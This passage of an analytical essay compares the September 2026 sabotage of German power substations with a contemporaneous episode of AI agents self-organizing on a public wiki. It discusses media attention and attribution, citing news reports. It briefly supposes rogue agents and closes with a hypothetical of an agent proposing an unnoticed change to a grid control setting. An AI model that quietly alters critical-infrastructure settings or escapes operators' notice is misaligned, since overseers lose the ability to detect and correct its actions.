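In the same week, someone attacked Germany's power grid without any known help from AI. On 1 September 2026 police found more than a dozen rocket-like devices at a substation near the Jänschwalde coal plant. One had carried a cable into a high-voltage line and caused a short circuit. *Germany probes suspected sabotage after disruption at 2 power substations* (Grieshaber and Ciobanu, 2026) reports that another short circuit hit the Bergheim substation near Cologne that evening. Five coal units totalling 4,200 MW went offline, but there was no general power outage.

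Machine contrasts the attacks with the excitement about the wiki and argues that low-tech sabotage can do much more real damage, at least for now. The point about damage is fair. The complaint that AI drew too much attention is weaker, because the attacks led to a search lasting days and to international coverage. Nobody seems to have measured the coverage of the two stories, so the complaint is based on an impression.

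A new kind of incident can also deserve more attention than its damage alone would justify. People already knew that someone with explosives could damage a substation, so the attacks told them little new. Far fewer had expected thousands of agents to organize themselves on a public website. The wiki posts did no known physical harm, but they were better evidence of what agents might do later. For decisions about physical security, such as where to build fences, the substation attacks still matter more.

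Attribution was also much easier for the German investigators. Within a day, police in Essen said they were assuming a crime rather than a technical defect at Bergheim, according to Associated Press' *German authorities probe suspected sabotage after 2 power substation disruptions* (2026). They had physical evidence, including letters claiming responsibility, home-made rockets and a tent containing explosive charges, as listed in Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Mutmaßlicher Strom-Saboteur gefasst* (2026). Associated Press' *Police arrest suspect in Germany power grid attacks after dayslong search* (2026) reports that on 8 September police arrested a 48-year-old man who had explosives near another power plant.

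It took longer to find out who was responsible than to establish that it was sabotage. At first, state ministers said they could not rule out foreign powers, and one also mentioned left-wing extremists. Suspecting a foreign power was understandable, because on the day of the attacks the federal government had blamed Russia for an attempted drone attack on an airport. A week later, the federal interior minister said the attacks looked like "climate terrorism" by one person (Cochino, 2026, *Poliția germană a reținut un suspect după atacurile asupra rețelei electrice*). The first explanation to come to mind was the one already in the news, and after a year of stories about rogue agents, people could just as easily suspect AI in the next unexplained blackout.

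Chance also helped the German police when a passerby noticed a suspicious device near a substation in Dormagen on 3 September, according to The Insider's *Germany investigates new attempted sabotage at power substation* (2026). A passerby could not notice that an armed amount had changed from 600 to 300 MW. Someone with access to the control system would have to look for the change and have a reason to ask whether an agent had proposed it.
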